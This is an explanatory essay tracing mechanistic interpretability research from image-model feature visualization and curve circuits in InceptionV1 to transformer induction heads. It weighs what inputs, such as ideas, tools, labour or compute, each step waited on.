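# How mechanistic interpretability matured, from image-model circuits in 2020 to attribution graphs in 2025, and what each step waited on

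## What mechanistic interpretability tries to do, and how to tell what a step waited on

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, which algorithms the network has learned. Interpretability as a whole includes every method for explaining a network's outputs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish the mechanistic branch by its attempt to characterise the internal circuitry systematically. Many older methods only identify which parts of the input mattered. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that such methods measure how sensitive the output is to the input but do not show how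 the model computed it.

Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse-engineering software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but hardly anyone can read. Training a neural network produces something like the binary directly, without any source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah compares the network's architecture to the processor, its learned parameters to the binary, its changing internal values to the program's state, and its neurons (or combinations of them) to variables. Researchers want to recover the missing source code. Olah suspects that doing this for any interesting network is harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel without knowing anything about it.

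### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in such a network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. In many image networks that function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron outputs

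a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and a is its activation on that input. A positive weight means that the earlier value excites the neuron, a negative weight that it inhibits it. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its input. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is to say a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the errors in the network's outputs on example data. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. Nobody chooses what a particular neuron should respond to, so people have to find out.

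A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually taken to be a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes that direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things, which makes circuits harder to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

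A convolutional network, the standard design for images when this research began, applies the same weights at every position in an image. A curve detector is one set of weights that produces a separate output at each position. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" for the output at one position and "channel" for the outputs at all positions, though many authors say "neuron" for both. The connection between two detectors is a small grid of weights, say five by five, with one weight for each relative position. These weights are fairly easy to interpret once the features at both ends are known. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a car detector is excited by window detectors towards the top of the grid and by wheel detectors towards the bottom.

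Their main subject was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier with around 10,000 distinct neurons. When it opened a series on the network, the online journal Distill described that number as large but within reach of a group effort.

### Transformers

Language models such as GPT-3 use a different design, the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and then carries one running vector per token position from the bottom of the network to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back in, so the final vector at each position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. A last matrix converts this sum into a score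 for each possible next token.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For the position i that it is writing to, a head scores every position j up to and including i, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and takes a weighted mix of what it finds there. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing xⱼ for the residual stream at position j, the head computes

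Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)  and  outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where the W's are learned matrices and softmax is the function that turns scores into proportions. The formula falls into two halves. W_Q and W_K together settle where the head takes information from, and researchers call that half the QK circuit. W_V and W_O settle what the head copies from there and how it writes it down: the OV circuit. Programs that run transformers never multiply these matrices together in advance, because it would be horribly inefficient. Elhage and colleagues do so on paper because it makes the head easier to understand.

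Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers are ordinary layers of neurons that read the residual stream at each position separately and write back to the same position. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Some of what worked on image networks does not carry over to transformers. In a convolutional network, the weights fix the route between two neurons. In a transformer, the route that information takes depends on the input, because the proportions Aᵢⱼ change with every text. The residual stream is also harder to interpret one coordinate at a time. Functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons some reason to be meaningful. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such reason, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

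Many more neurons also write to the stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model the ratio has reached a hundred to one. Olah reports seeing a lot more superposition in transformers than in vision models. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

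### Finding the parts and testing the description

Sawant and Krejčí describe the research as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description against the model's behaviour, starting again if it fails. The candidate parts may be neurons, attention heads, or directions found by another method. To describe a part, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most or, with image networks, start from random noise and adjust the picture step by step until the neuron responds strongly. Circuit research also traces how the parts connect, using the network's weights.

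Researchers test an explanation by intervening in the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can ablate a component, usually by setting its activation to zero, or use activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from another run. They can also edit the weights. Olah and colleagues regard circuits as falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit will do.

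In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. For example, after researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect reflects both the loss and the compensation. They compare this to a case from neuroscience, in which briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs and derive from it which quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same.

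### The main steps, 2017 to 2025

Eight works mark the main steps in this development. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* dealt with image networks. Elhage and colleagues, and then Olsson and colleagues, applied the approach to transformers. *Toy Models of Superposition* deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that split another network's activations into features. *Circuit Tracing* linked such features into graphs of how a model reaches its answer to one prompt.

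| Date | Work | Model studied |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an image classifier |
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In* | Mainly InceptionV1 |
| 22 December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Transformers of at most two layers, without MLP layers |
| 8 March 2022 | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | 34 transformers of different sizes |
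| 14 September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Very small networks trained on artificial data |
| 4 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | A one-layer transformer |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model |
| 27 March 2025 | *Circuit Tracing* | An 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model |

Olah is an author of all eight papers in the table, and the six since 2021 come from one company, Anthropic. The table therefore covers a single line of research, and the accounts of its delays come from a small, overlapping group of people.

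### Serial and parallel research

Seven and a half years separate the first row from the last. Whether more money and people could have shortened that matters to anyone who thinks safety research is in a race with the systems it studies. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, illustrated the worry with a toy model in 2022. In the model, making a generally intelligent AI system safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 researchers would finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people join in, so extra staff can never bring the total below 25 years. If such AI were 26 years away, work that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if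 that work also completed all 900 person-years of the five-year pieces.

Soares did not offer the numbers as estimates, and he said the real landscape is more complex. As a rule of thumb, he considered work parallel if it is close to observing how current systems behave, because many people can observe at once, and serial if it needs the right concepts first. He also thought that alignment researchers do not "stack": a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time, because a talented newcomer tends to open a new direction.

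Soares's clearest example of parallel work was many people with good transparency tools studying how an artificial mind thinks. One reply was that parts of interpretability also look serial, since somebody has to find out how to interpret transformers at all before a large group can help. If the steps in the table mostly waited for more people, Soares's classification looks right, and earlier hiring would have brought them forward. If they mostly waited for ideas, each of which needed the one before, a good part of the field was serial. This test is rough, since twenty people searching for an idea may well find it sooner than two.

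### Limiting inputs

A research step needs an insight, enough computing power, software tools, access to a suitable model, and people's time. It becomes possible when the last of these arrives. That input is the limiting one, though it may not be the most important or the most expensive. If the hardware and models for an experiment existed in 2018 but nobody thought of the experiment until 2022, insight was the limiting input, even if the experiment took a lot of computing.

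Four questions help to identify it:

1. Could researchers have run the experiment earlier, on the hardware and models then available? If so, compute and model access drop out. Olah, for one, says that people can study superposition without much compute.
2. Did anyone try earlier, and why did the attempt fail? A failed attempt often points to the missing piece. If nobody tried, the idea was probably missing, or the interest.
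3. What do the authors say held them up? Elhage and colleagues, for example, write that they had much less success with MLP layers and that further progress would require individually interpretable neurons, of which they had found few.
4. How fast did others repeat the result or reach it independently? Quick repetition suggests that everything except the idea was already lying around. Slow repetition suggests scarce models, compute or labour. When two groups arrive independently at about the same time, some shared input had probably just become available.

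Hindsight distorts the answer to question 1 most of all. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that neurons are perhaps not the right units for understanding a network. Olah and colleagues discussed the same neuron again in 2020, this time with superposition as the likely explanation. That explanation was less obvious in 2017 than it looks now, because *Feature Visualization* also admitted to having almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any existed. Even if the machines of the day could have run an experiment, it may have been one of hundreds that looked equally promising.

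Publication dates a few months apart are also weak evidence of the order in which people did the work. Olah began trying to read neurons' mechanisms from their weights in 2018 and presented the ideas in a keynote in 2019, but *Zoom In* didn't appear until March 2020. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues were already describing what they had seen in large models, eleven weeks before the paper with those results appeared. An "independent" result published a few months after another may have been under way for a year.

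It is hardest to tell what a step waited on when it needed several inputs at once. *Zoom In* needed the idea that individual weights deserve study, tools that Olah and others had to build, and, by its authors' estimate, "thousands of hours" of looking at neurons. The published record does not always show which input was in place last. Inputs can also substitute for one another, since a good tool saves labour and a patient team can work without the tool for a while. When two inputs seem to have arrived together, it is sensible to name both.

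## Features and circuits in image models, 2014 to 2021

In 2014, InceptionV1 won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into categories, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. The trained network was public and small by later standards, but about six years passed before *Zoom In* showed how to read algorithms from its weights. This was partly because a person has to find out a great deal before they can interpret a single weight in the middle of such a network.

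### Making an image that excites one neuron

The weights in the first layer are easy to read because they apply to the red, green and blue values of pixels. Researchers often published pictures of them but almost never looked at the weights in deeper layers. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview by 80,000 Hours, Olah suggests that people didn't know what the inputs and outputs of the deeper weights stood for, so they couldn't tell what the weights meant.

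The photographs that activate a neuron most can mislead, because each contains many things at once. For one neuron in the layer called 3b, many of the top photographs show clocks, although the evidence is that it responds to curves. Feature visualization gets round this by building an image from scratch:

1. Choose a neuron or channel, and start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run x through the network and calculate the gradient ∇a(x). For every pixel, this gives how much the activation a would rise if the pixel's value rose slightly.
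3. Change all the pixels a little in that direction: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size.
4. Repeat with the new image until the activation is high.

This is gradient ascent on the image, with the weights held fixed, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation.

Without further constraints, this method fills the image with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore regularise, which means adding a constraint that keeps the image closer to natural ones. *Feature Visualization* sorts these constraints into three families. The first penalises fine detail by maximising a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This also suppresses genuine edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image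 slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron afterwards can build up. The third uses a separate model that has learned what natural images look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but it is unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the separate model.

It also helps to take the steps in coordinates that use spatial frequencies instead of pixels and remove the usual correlations between colours. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but not the locations of the peaks.

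A single image can still mislead. For one neuron in layer 4a, the procedure produced the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was mostly the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated the neuron.

The core idea of feature visualisation dates from 2009, and most of the notable papers that followed were about regularisation. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new constraints to make the images more recognisable. By November 2017, Google's researchers could visualise what every neuron in InceptionV1 detected.

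### Reading a connection

In a convolutional layer with a five-by-five grid, the sum that a neuron computes at position p, before ReLU, is

z(p) = b + Σ_c Σ_d W_c(d) · a_c(p + d)

where c runs over the channels of the previous layer and d over the 25 relative positions. For each earlier channel c, W_c is thus a small picture of where that feature counts for the later neuron and where it counts against it.

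The picture is slightly idealised. In InceptionV1, many of the larger grids follow a step that compresses the channels, with a ReLU in between. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and leave out the ReLU.

They generalised from such readings to three claims. First, features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions. Second, weights connect features into circuits, which people can study as rigorously as features. Third, analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks, a claim they called universality. They described all three as speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which (that cells form much as crystals do) was badly wrong.

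### Ten curve detectors

The best evidence for the claim about features comes from ten curve-detecting neurons in layer 3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study these neurons because they are only a modest step from edge detectors, whose existence hardly anyone disputes, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. Each neuron responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Together the ten cover most orientations, and some other neurons, which each respond to two orientations, help fill the gaps.

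The team did much of the work on one of the ten neurons, number 379, by hand. Its sum before ReLU averages about −200 across the dataset, and it fires in only 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The groups matched different levels of activation fairly well, but many patches he had marked as having no curve still excited the neuron. When the team visualised which earlier neurons had contributed, faint curves often appeared in these patches. By then Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing after-images and couldn't trust his own eyes. It is plausible that he had missed faint curves, but the argument is a little circular because it uses the network's features to overrule a human label.

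Strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary frequency chart, so the team weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, but the 55% figure alone would not convince a sceptic.

The other tests provide stronger evidence. When the team rotated photographs that excited one detector, its activation fell while the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. They also drew curves of every radius and orientation, and some of these drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew steadily as the team rounded off the corners. The drawings also revealed a weakness, in that barely visible changes to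 a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights show how the network builds these curve detectors. The previous layer, 3a, already contains cruder ones. The grid of weights connecting an early detector to a later one of the same orientation has positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around it. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short, correctly oriented pieces of curve along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's orientation, a symmetry the researchers call equivariance. Because of this symmetry, they had to understand the connections only once, and Olah estimates that it simplified the curve circuit fifty-fold.

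In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported rebuilding curve detectors without any training, which would probably have failed if their account of the detectors were wrong. As Olah (2020) describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the researchers' understanding of lines, edges and early curves. They then ran the same synthetic curves through both versions, and the hand-written neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. Researchers can also splice such a replacement into the original network in place of the part they believe they understand.

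This is much stronger evidence than a set of striking pictures, because it shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The description may still be incomplete. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights in the learned circuit whose role they don't understand, and two circuits can respond similarly to synthetic curves but differently to real photographs.

### Unexpected features and higher layers

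A person might have guessed that a vision model would detect curves, but high-low frequency detectors were a surprise. They respond when one side of a patch has fine, sharp texture and the other side is smooth, and they initially confused the researchers. This contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background, and boundary detectors in the next layer combine it with other cues, such as changes in colour. Olah says he never heard anyone predict high-low frequency detectors, so they count against the suspicion that researchers only find in a network what they already expected.

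A circuit for dogs' heads spans four layers. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many neurons for dogs. One set of neurons builds up a head facing left and a mirrored set builds up a head facing right, and each set inhibits the other. In the last layer, neurons that take input from both sets respond to a dog's head in either pose. The network could have detected dogs from fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found a more structured solution. When they removed a detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This edit tests the claimed direction of the circuit, though Olah's slides give no error rates.

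Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into groups.

| Layer | Typical neurons |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Detectors for edges at a fixed position (Gabor filters) and for colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that tolerate a shift in position or a swap of light and dark |
| conv2d2 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners |
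| mixed3a | Early curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency contrasts, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | Full curves, spirals, object boundaries, parted fur, crude small heads |

Some of the circuits behind these groups compute simple logic. The detector for black-and-white images has almost only negative weights, from neurons that detect colours, so it computes roughly "none of these colours is present". The researchers suspect that some of the groups in the table are real families, but they call many others categories of convenience. They spent only a few minutes on some neurons, while others have their own articles. In mixed3b they also found many neurons that fit no simple description, such as some that respond to certain animal parts but also to many other things.

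### Do other networks learn the same things?

Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four quite different networks, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier research had shown that different networks can develop neurons with highly correlated activations. That doesn't prove the neurons detect the same feature, because a detector for fur texture would also correlate with a detector for dogs' bodies. Proving universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits, would require running the same tests on the same families of features in many models, then comparing the models' weights.

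By 2021, Olah had another example in CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions. Its early layers contained many of the familiar features, but its later layers had much more abstract neurons, such as one that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow" and "lemon". In the models trained on scenes, the later layers had neurons for the viewing angle of a building but no dog neurons. Olah also noted in 2020 that some models trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. So the claim holds up best for the early layers of networks trained on varied photographs.

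### The neuron for cats and cars

*Feature Visualization* shows a polysemantic neuron in layer 4e that responds to both cats and cars. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no shared shape or texture that might explain the combination.

In layer 4c, one neuron detects only cars. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs. The network had therefore separated cars before mixing them with other features, which suggests that it had not simply failed to separate cats from cars in the similar case. Olah and colleagues guessed that the network mixes features to save neurons, which was the start of the superposition hypothesis.

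Such neurons were a serious obstacle for circuit research, because nobody could tell which of a neuron's meanings a given weight served. Researchers also had no obvious replacement for the neuron as a unit. *Feature Visualization* had tried random directions in activation space and found that they often looked interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into one with purer features, or to train networks whose neurons don't mix meanings, but in 2020 they had no method for either. Olah also asked that year whether some features stay hidden because they are only ever small parts of many neurons.

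### The charge of cherry-picking

Many machine-learning researchers doubted that any of this proved much. A colleague whom Olah respected had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". The circuits articles showed pictures of selected neurons, out of about 10,000, rather than the benchmark scores usual in the field. Other research had suggested that image networks rely mainly on texture, or that seemingly interpretable neurons were often misunderstood.

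*Zoom In* answers that the discovery of cells under the microscope was also a qualitative result, and it founded a field. Olah adds that summary statistics can hide what matters, as in Anscombe's quartet, a group of datasets with the same means and standard deviations that look very different when plotted. I think this reply is only half convincing. It shows that a qualitative finding can be important, but many things people thought they saw through early instruments were not there.

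The better replies are those a critic can check. *An Overview of Early Vision* lists every neuron in the five layers it covers, including those the team couldn't make sense of. Readers can click on any neuron to see the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer that are most strongly connected to it. Editing the dog circuit and writing curve detectors by hand also tested predictions that could have failed. But the most thoroughly tested neurons were among the easiest, close to the input and simple to draw examples for. The broader claim in *Zoom In* that a typical neuron is understandable rests mostly on the team's experience of looking at neurons.

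### Why it took six years

The wait was not due to a lack of compute or access. The network was available throughout, and the tools released with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* in 2015 could already display a trained network's activations live from a webcam. Image networks are also unusually convenient to study because they reuse the same weights at every position. Olah thinks this may give them 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network, few enough for people to look at each one.

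Visualization tools explain more of the delay. Until researchers found good constraints for generating images of what neurons respond to, they could not quickly tell what thousands of deeper neurons did. The timing fits, since Olah began studying the weights in 2018, soon after *Feature Visualization* appeared. That March, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, a free library for making such images, with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser without setup. By mid-2018, Olah had noticed that the curve neurons formed a family and was sketching the first experiments on them.

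Two better-known tools came too late to be what circuits research had been waiting for. OpenAI and Google released activation atlases, which map combinations of activations across a layer, in March 2019. OpenAI Microscope followed in April 2020, a month after *Zoom In*. OpenAI describes it as a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models. InfoQ (2020) also gives the number as eight, but VentureBeat counted nine. Microscope mainly helped other researchers join the work by giving every neuron a web page they could refer to.

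For curve detectors, at least, the last thing missing was arguably the idea of studying them closely. Published figures had hinted at them as early as 2013, and someone could have run several of the later tests in 2014, since these needed only photographs, drawings and patience. Apparently nobody thought that ten neurons deserved the effort. Olah had first tried to understand networks through topology and then by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions, but neither worked well for him. He settled on going through the neurons and their connections, an approach he calls "almost stupidly simple". He decided this was worth doing even though many people in the field expected to find a mess.

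After that decision, progress depended on people's time. The team expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. The first prototypes date from mid-2018, and *Curve Circuits* came out on 30 January 2021. In 2020 the project's open chat channel had more than 300 members, but Olah counted only about 20 active participants and about ten researchers working on circuits projects. By then the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, the team understood only about a quarter of the rest.

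Progress probably depended on better tools until late 2017 and on more labour from 2018 on, once a few people had decided that the labour was worthwhile. Extra computers would have made little difference, but extra people could have helped, because different researchers can study different families of neurons at the same time. This is close to what Soares meant by parallel work. The evidence comes mainly from the team's own accounts, and a group that failed with the same tools would have left little record.

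### Why the work slowed after 2021

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped found Anthropic, which concentrated on large models and their safety. The largest circuit his team had carefully understood by then had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He told 80,000 Hours that this gap was the main drawback of the approach. He hoped to narrow it by using shortcuts such as equivariance and studying larger structures made of many circuits, and he said that having 1,000 people audit an important model was not an entirely crazy idea. Finishing the analysis of InceptionV1 would not have closed the gap, and the remaining neurons were mostly in the later layers, where neurons with several meanings made analysis harder. The method also did not carry over directly to language models, where the route information takes depends on the text.

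*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to get around the network's mixed neurons and found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed. The researchers first had to correct a popular port of Lucid to newer software. The port had introduced small differences in one type of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers needed to be sure that they were studying the same network as in 2020.

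## Attention-head circuits in transformers, 2021 to 2023

Researchers could read a circuit in InceptionV1 from the grid of weights between two neurons in neighbouring layers. A transformer has no such grid, because the attention proportions Aᵢⱼ change with every text. Its layers also aren't limited to using the output of the layer just before them, since all layers share the residual stream. A head in layer 20 can use something that layer 2 wrote, and the layers in between may have left it unchanged or partly erased it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

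The shared stream also made the solution possible. Since layers communicate only by adding vectors to it, one can multiply the output weights of any layer by the input weights of any later layer. The product, called virtual weights, shows how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. It serves roughly the same purpose as the grid of weights in an image model.

### A transformer as a sum of paths

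To simplify the problem, Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, kept at most two layers of attention (usually with 12 heads each), and ignored constant terms and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

The vector tⱼ has a one in the slot for the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. The matrix W_E turns tⱼ into the vector that enters the residual stream, and the matrix W_U turns the final vector at each position into logits, the scores for every possible next token. For each head, the QK circuit uses W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and the OV circuit uses W_OV = W_O W_V.

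With no attention layers at all, the logits at position i are W_U W_E tᵢ. This model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, every head h adds something to the stream before W_U reads it:

logitsᵢ = W_U (W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ)

Multiplying out the bracket gives

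logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ

The model is now a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores, one direct and one through each head. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it gives the amount by which a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token if the head attends to it. A second matrix of the same size, W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens. The softmax is the only nonlinear step, so if one runs the model once, records the attention proportions and holds them fixed, the rest of the model is linear.

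Each head in a one-layer model therefore implements rules about three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. One such rule makes "mind" more likely to come next if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in". The QK table links "keep" to the current token, and the OV table links "keep" to the next one, but nothing in the head links the current token to the next. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make the erroneous "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

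Whether this amounts to understanding the model is debatable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but nobody can hold all of it in mind. To summarize the tables, they looked for copying and found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly do it, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that same token next. They measured copying with the eigenvalues of the OV table, which tend to be positive when tokens raise their own scores, but they acknowledge that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues without copying every token.

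A model with two layers of 12 heads expands into 13 × 13 = 169 kinds of path. One passes through no head, 24 pass through a single head, and 144 pass through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues ablated all 144 two-head paths together, which barely hurt the model. The second layer's gain came instead through its attention scores, which its heads compute from a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. An earlier head can therefore change where a later one attends. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition when the earlier head's output enters through W_K.

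### The induction head

The model used K-composition to build induction heads. Suppose the model has to predict the token that follows "Aunt" in a text where "Aunt Sally" appeared some sentences earlier.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Sally" it finds "Aunt", and it writes into the stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt".
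2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Aunt" compares the current token with what each earlier position recorded about its predecessor. "Sally" matches, so it gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

The match in step 2 has a definite form in the weights. The part of the induction head's score that passes through the previous-token head is

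score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W′_OV W_E) tⱼ₋₁

where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W′_OV to the previous-token head. If the bracketed table has large values where a token meets itself, the score is high whenever the token before position j equals the current one. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention score for "Sally" depends only on "Sally" and the current token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In the weights, both the matching table and the copying table of every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues, a result that the method used to pick out these heads did not guarantee.

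After publication, the team found a bug in its own linear-algebra library. One diagram had shown a single previous-token head supplying all the induction heads, with no other significant composition. In the corrected version, the basic mechanism is the same, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

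Nobody could multiply out a large model in this way, so Olsson and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that induction heads matter there too, by asking how much of a model's in-context learning comes from them. They defined in-context learning as later tokens in a text being easier to predict than early ones, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. To identify induction heads, they gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured whether a head attended to the right token and made it more likely.

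Their 34 models included 12 small ones with one to six layers, half of them without MLP layers, and six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models that were trained only on books or had a modified architecture. The team saved copies of the weights throughout training, 200 for each small model and 14 or 15 for each larger one.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. (At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the context as early in it.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

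To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely form at the same time, the team intervened in two ways. In some models, they let each head blend the key vector at position j with the one at j − 1, which gives the head information about the preceding token without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than they otherwise did. The team also ablated individual heads in the small models, more than 50,000 times in total. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to depend on induction heads.

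Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The rating in the bottom right cell looks too high. The team ran no ablations on the larger models, partly because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. Snapshots of those models came at doubling intervals, so only about one fell inside the critical window, too few to show how abrupt the change was. The paper acknowledges that other kinds of composition may have formed at the same moment, and larger models have more heads available for them. The score also ignores the first ten tokens, where larger models gain most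 of their advantage, so it ended up at about 0.4 nats for every model that had gone through the change, whether it had two layers or forty.

Only a handful of examples show induction heads in large models doing more than copying exact words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when the same passage appeared in English, French and German. Another head, given made-up lines such as "April fish", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern. These examples don't establish how often induction heads behave this way. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that the heads "may be critical" for in-context learning and that relatively little was known about how they emerge.

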